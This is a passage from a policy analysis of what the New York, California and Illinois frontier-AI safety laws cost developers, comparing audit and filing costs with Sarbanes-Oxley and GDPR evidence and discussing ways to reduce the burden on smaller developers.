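| Audit | Host outside evaluators on terms they negotiate | A yearly compliance audit in Illinois from 2028 |
| Filings and fees | Nothing comparable | Quarterly risk summaries, plus disclosure statements and fees in New York and Illinois |
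| Delay | Hold models back when they choose to | No waiting period in the states; emergency orders under the federal bill |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a finding that the major developers already publish safety plans voluntarily, though not all developers disclose enough. Sponsors of California's SB 53 wrote in a letter that the bill required little of large companies beyond what they already did voluntarily and put no burden on smaller ones (quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

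The claim about large companies is plausible for OpenAI or Anthropic, but a developer that has never written a safety plan would have to pay the full cost of writing one. The laws therefore cost the most for developers that had little safety work in place. That seems fair if a company neglected safety, but less fair if it is a newcomer that grew quickly. The claim about smaller companies is slightly wrong, because any developer above the compute threshold has to publish reports and disclose incidents.

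Even an experienced developer has some new costs. Its safety team could write a voluntary plan alone, but lawyers will want to check every promise in a plan that a state can enforce. New York requires the plan to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them. A developer can write one plan to New York's standard and use it in all three states. It must still send its internal-use summaries to three agencies, which means 12 filings a year on the usual quarterly schedule, though much of the text can be the same.

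Delaying a release could easily cost more than all the paperwork. If a new model would bring in $10 million a month, holding it back for two months would cost $20 million in revenue. But the state laws don't require a developer to wait for approval, and the transparency report is due only by the day of release. Most delay would come from the developer's own tests, which a careful company would have run anyway.

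### What the published estimates measure

According to California's legislative analysts, the state Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster, would cost another $2.5 million. These are the agencies' own workload forecasts, and the Justice Department's includes reviewing incident reports, a job the final bill gave mainly to the Office of Emergency Services.

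New York has set aside $10.4 million to carry out the RAISE Act, covering computer systems and a team to oversee compliance, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. That figure doesn't show what companies will spend, but developers will have to pay some of it back. California covers its costs mostly from general taxation, while New York and Illinois charge large developers "pro rata" shares of the cost of running the law. Illinois can also add any deficit from earlier years. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the amount of the Illinois fee is unspecified.

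As with the federal registration fee, the statutes don't specify how to divide the cost. Suppose New York recovers $10.4 million in one year from ten developers with $1 trillion in combined revenue, one of which has $500 million in revenue. That company would pay $1.04 million if the state divided the cost equally, but $5,200 if it divided the cost by revenue. The choice of formula could therefore matter more to a mid-sized developer than most of the disputed paperwork requirements, and the two states can choose one without new legislation.

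Lobbyists most often quote a figure of 17% for compliance costs in Europe. ACT | The App Association, a trade group, cites a 2021 study, led by the think tank CEPS for the European Commission, that put compliance at 17.22% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. The study estimated that the staff time needed for five requirements would cost €29,277 for a system that cost €170,000 to build, assuming the company wasn't already doing any of the work.

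The study covered high-risk uses such as hiring software. It doesn't estimate the cost of the rules for general-purpose models or the Code of Practice, because lawmakers added those rules later. Its 17% figure also doesn't carry over to much larger projects. It would imply a cost of about $170 million for a $1 billion development programme, but the cost of documenting a model doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of training it.

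Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a projection that Colorado will lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output because of its AI law. That law covers AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance, so it applies to ordinary employers and lenders. Even if the projection is right, it can't be used to estimate the cost of a law that applies to only a handful of developers.

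### Where the $600 billion comes from

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) sums two gains to the federal budget from 2026 through 2035. The total is far larger than any of the figures above, but it is not an estimate of compliance costs.

CCIA bases the larger gain, $561 billion, on a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. CCIA attributes that entire increase to preemption, then assumes that the federal government collects 17.3% of the extra output in tax each year.

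The other $39 billion comes from cheaper federal contracts. The government spends about $1.3 trillion a decade on professional services. CCIA assumes that preemption would raise contractors' use of AI by 20%, and that AI makes workers 15% more productive:

0.20 × 0.15 × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion

The tax estimate assumes the extreme case in which the economy gets all of the forecast benefit from AI with preemption and none without it. Penn Wharton forecast the effect of AI, not of preemption, and many people already use AI in states that regulate it. If state laws reduced the gain by a tenth, the same method would give about $56 billion in lost tax revenue. Frontier safety laws would account for only part of that.

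In another paper, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, put the total at up to $269 billion, with up to $204 billion from taxes and $65 billion from procurement. The tax figures in his two papers differ by a factor of nearly three. CCIA has an interest in the answer because it lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive reports.

### What an audit might cost

The size of the team gives a rough estimate of an audit's cost. If each specialist costs $500,000 a year with overheads, twice what California's Justice Department expects to spend per position, three people reading documents for three weeks would cost about $87,000. Six people working for four months, the size of Apollo Research's current study of OpenAI, would cost $1 million. If they also used $400,000 worth of computing, as METR and Redwood did when they reviewed the Hugging Face attack, the total would be $1.4 million.

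The second audit costs 16 times as much as the first, and the Illinois act arguably permits both. A legislature can't estimate the price of an audit well until it decides how thorough the audit must be. Neither audit's price includes the time of the developer's own staff, who would have to find records and answer questions.

The table shows how the total burden varies with company size if a large developer's new duties cost an assumed $5 million a year for staff, lawyers, filings, fees and the audit. No study supports that number, so the table also shows results for much lower and much higher costs.

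| Yearly cost as a share of | If $1 million | If $5 million (assumed) | If $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $50 million a year | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Revenue of $500 million a year | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |
| Revenue of $70 billion a year | 0.001% | 0.007% | 0.03% |
| One year's share of $1 billion in AI spending over three years | 0.3% | 1.5% | 6% |

If compliance costs $5 million, it takes 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue and about 0.007% at one with $70 billion, a 140-fold difference. The real difference is probably smaller, because a bigger company has more models, staff and release decisions to audit, which raises its costs.

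A $5 million cost is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million a year, but no state would require a safety plan or an audit from a company with that revenue. The federal bill would, if the company had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. That is an average of at least $333 million a year, most of which must come from investors, and $5 million is at most 1.5% of it. For a developer funded mainly by investors, spending is a better measure than revenue of what it can afford.

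The company with $500 million in revenue has more reason to object. If its profit margin is 10%, the $5 million cost would take a tenth of its profit. It could cover the cost by raising prices 1%, but a rival with $70 billion in revenue would need to raise them only 0.007%. Customers who can switch would probably not pay the difference, so the smaller developer's owners would bear most of the cost, or the company would spend less on research.

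### What happened to small listed companies

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act offers the best evidence on how a compulsory audit affects smaller companies. It requires managers to assess the controls behind a company's accounts and an outside auditor to check that assessment. Companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million had extra time to comply, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's check.

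*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev 2010) compares companies with floats just above the $75 million threshold to companies just below it. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference between them probably comes from the rule. Audit fees roughly doubled for the small companies that had to comply, and on balance the rule reduced their market value.

The cost fell as people learned how to do the work. A 2009 Securities and Exchange Commission survey of companies subject to the auditor's check found that section 404 cost them an average of $2.87 million a year before regulators simplified the rules in 2007 and $2.33 million afterwards. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year companies lost their exemption. The first frontier audits will probably be unusually expensive too, so a legislature that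 judged the policy by its first year would overstate the long-term cost.

Some companies stayed small to avoid securities regulation. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that companies below the exemption threshold invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found unusually many companies just under several regulatory thresholds. From the size of these clusters, they estimated that the disclosure and governance rules they studied cost the median listed company a combined 4.1% of its market value. But these costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

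A frontier developer with $490 million in revenue has a similar incentive. If crossing the threshold costs $5 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar it earns, it needs $25 million in new revenue to break even. A company growing by 5% a year might stay below the threshold, but one that doubles its sales every year would lose far more by holding back than it would save. Most companies that can afford to train a frontier model want to grow that fast, so avoidance is more likely among slow-growing firms that train a single large model.

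The exemption also had costs. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. Some of them failed to disclose weaknesses in their controls, and the paper estimated that leaving those weaknesses uncorrected reduced later earnings by $719 million. With frontier models, much of the harm from a missed weakness would fall on people outside the company, so the company's savings are an even worse guide to whether an exemption is worthwhile.

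The comparison with section 404 works best for a developer just above $500 million in revenue, which has to buy the same kind of audit as much larger rivals. It works badly for start-ups, because a $75 million threshold left thousands of modest-sized companies subject to the full rule, while the frontier laws apply only to the few companies that train frontier models. Sarbanes-Oxley auditors also started with established accounting standards, so frontier auditors may take longer to bring their costs down.

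### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Critics of AI regulation often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

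The overall effect disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention. This suggests that website owners were partly reacting to uncertainty. An owner who didn't know what regulators would tolerate could feel safer with Google than with an unknown supplier. Customers of frontier developers might likewise choose a well-known developer over a lesser-known one in 2028 if they don't know how to read an audit report.

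*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. It attributes the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and finds that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, but the drop in new apps is more worrying because some of the missing apps might have become popular.

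These findings are weak evidence about frontier laws. The GDPR applied to a two-person app studio as soon as it handled the personal data of people in the EU, and it restricted how the studio could make money. The frontier laws place no duties on such a studio, even if its app runs on a frontier model. The app study would become more relevant if a legislature dropped the revenue test and cut the compute threshold a hundredfold.

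### Costs for companies that the laws don't cover

Lawyers expect these laws to create some work even for businesses that only buy AI services. After Illinois acted, a law firm's article in the National Law Review advised companies to ask AI suppliers for audit summaries and prompt notice of incidents, and to revise their own incident plans to match the new deadlines. It also recommended checking an AI developer's safety plan and audit records before investing in or buying the company.

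These small costs can add up. If 5,000 business customers each need ten hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour to review new contract terms, the total is $20 million, four times the assumed yearly cost to the developer. Most of that is avoidable, because the developer must publish a summary of its Illinois audit, which customers can read for free, and one set of standard terms would replace thousands of separate negotiations. The law firm's list is a prediction by people who sell this kind of advice, and nobody seems to have measured what customers have spent since California's law took effect.

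Companies near the thresholds have to spend money to find out whether they are covered. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide, recommends a memorandum recording how the developer counted its computing operations, what its affiliates earned, and how the model is connected to New York. A bank that fine-tunes a frontier model may need similar advice, because the statutes don't make clear whether the original training counts. An official answer would cost a state very little and save every such company a legal bill. Universities in New York are less affected because the RAISE Act exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges.

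Customers could also pay through higher prices. Suppose a start-up buys $100,000 worth of AI services a year, and its supplier passes the full $5 million on to customers in proportion to what they spend. The start-up pays $1,000 more if the supplier has annual sales of $500 million, and about $7 more if the supplier has annual sales of $70 billion.

### Ways to lighten the load

A legislature can reduce a smaller developer's costs by requiring less of it or by making the same duties cheaper to meet. The state laws mostly require less. They could make the increase in duties at $500 million in revenue more gradual by requiring an audit only every second year from companies that earn between $500 million and $2 billion. If an audit costs $1.4 million, this would save $700,000 a year on average, a modest part of the assumed $5 million. But a developer could then go nearly two years without an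 outside check, and it might release several models in that time.

Illinois gives a company 90 days to retain an auditor after it first qualifies as large, but no similar grace period for the safety plan. From 2028, a company whose revenue passed $500 million in one calendar year will need a plan on January 1 of the next. The company can see that date coming and prepare the plan in time. The audit deadline makes less sense, because an auditor who arrives in March may find a plan that is three months old and no release decisions to compare with it. If the audit were due a year after the plan, the auditor would have more to examine and the company could spread the cost.

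Newly listed companies already get this kind of help with Sarbanes-Oxley. They don't need the auditor's check in their first annual report, and since 2012 many have been exempt for up to five years. That would be far too long for AI, since a developer could go through several generations of models before its first audit.

**Shared and subsidised testing.** New York has opened an evaluation centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to test advanced AI systems and help officials review safety plans (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026)). California hopes CalCompute will give start-ups and researchers cheaper access to computing, including for safety tests, but the state's $2.5 million estimate covers only the planning. Public testing could spare a small developer from hiring its own biologists, but the developer might hesitate to send an early model to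 a centre that also advises its regulator.

Developers could share parts of a test without sharing their models. A laboratory trial needs about 430 novices in each group to detect a doubling of a 5% success rate, or 860 people for one model. Six developers running separate trials would need 5,160 people. Running the trials together would cut that to 3,010, because all six could compare their results with the same group of novices working without AI. The developers would have to agree on the tasks and test at about the same time, which is difficult when each wants to release its model first.

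The EU's AI Act says that reporting commitments in its codes of practice should take account of a company's size. The Code of Practice therefore allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies, including exemptions from some reporting, and lets them ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. These concessions are more necessary in Europe than in America because the European compute threshold is lower. It would presumptively cover the forty-person security company with the hacking model, for example. Because that company's model is dangerous, help with testing suits it better than an exemption from testing.

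A developer audited under federal rules might still have to meet state requirements separately. The Illinois act lets a developer comply by following federal rules that the state's emergency management agency has designated as equivalent, but those rules must require outside audits of both catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting. The federal bill's auditors would check compliance with the developer's own plan, and that plan might not cover every incident report, so the agency could refuse to designate the federal rules. The audit that Illinois itself requires doesn't cover the act's incident-reporting section either. New York can accept equivalent federal incident reports, though the developer must still send the state a copy, and it has no similar clause for safety plans.

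The Illinois clause covers only federal rules, so it wouldn't help developers if New York or California also required an audit. Three separate audits at $1.4 million each would cost a developer $4.2 million a year. One audit with $100,000 of extra checks for each of the other two states would cost $1.6 million. This would save the developer $2.6 million a year, far more than an audit every second year would, and each state would still get a yearly check. The states would have to agree on what the audit covers before each wrote its own version. That should be easier now than later, because the safety plans they require already have to cover the same ten subjects and only Illinois has an audit requirement to change.
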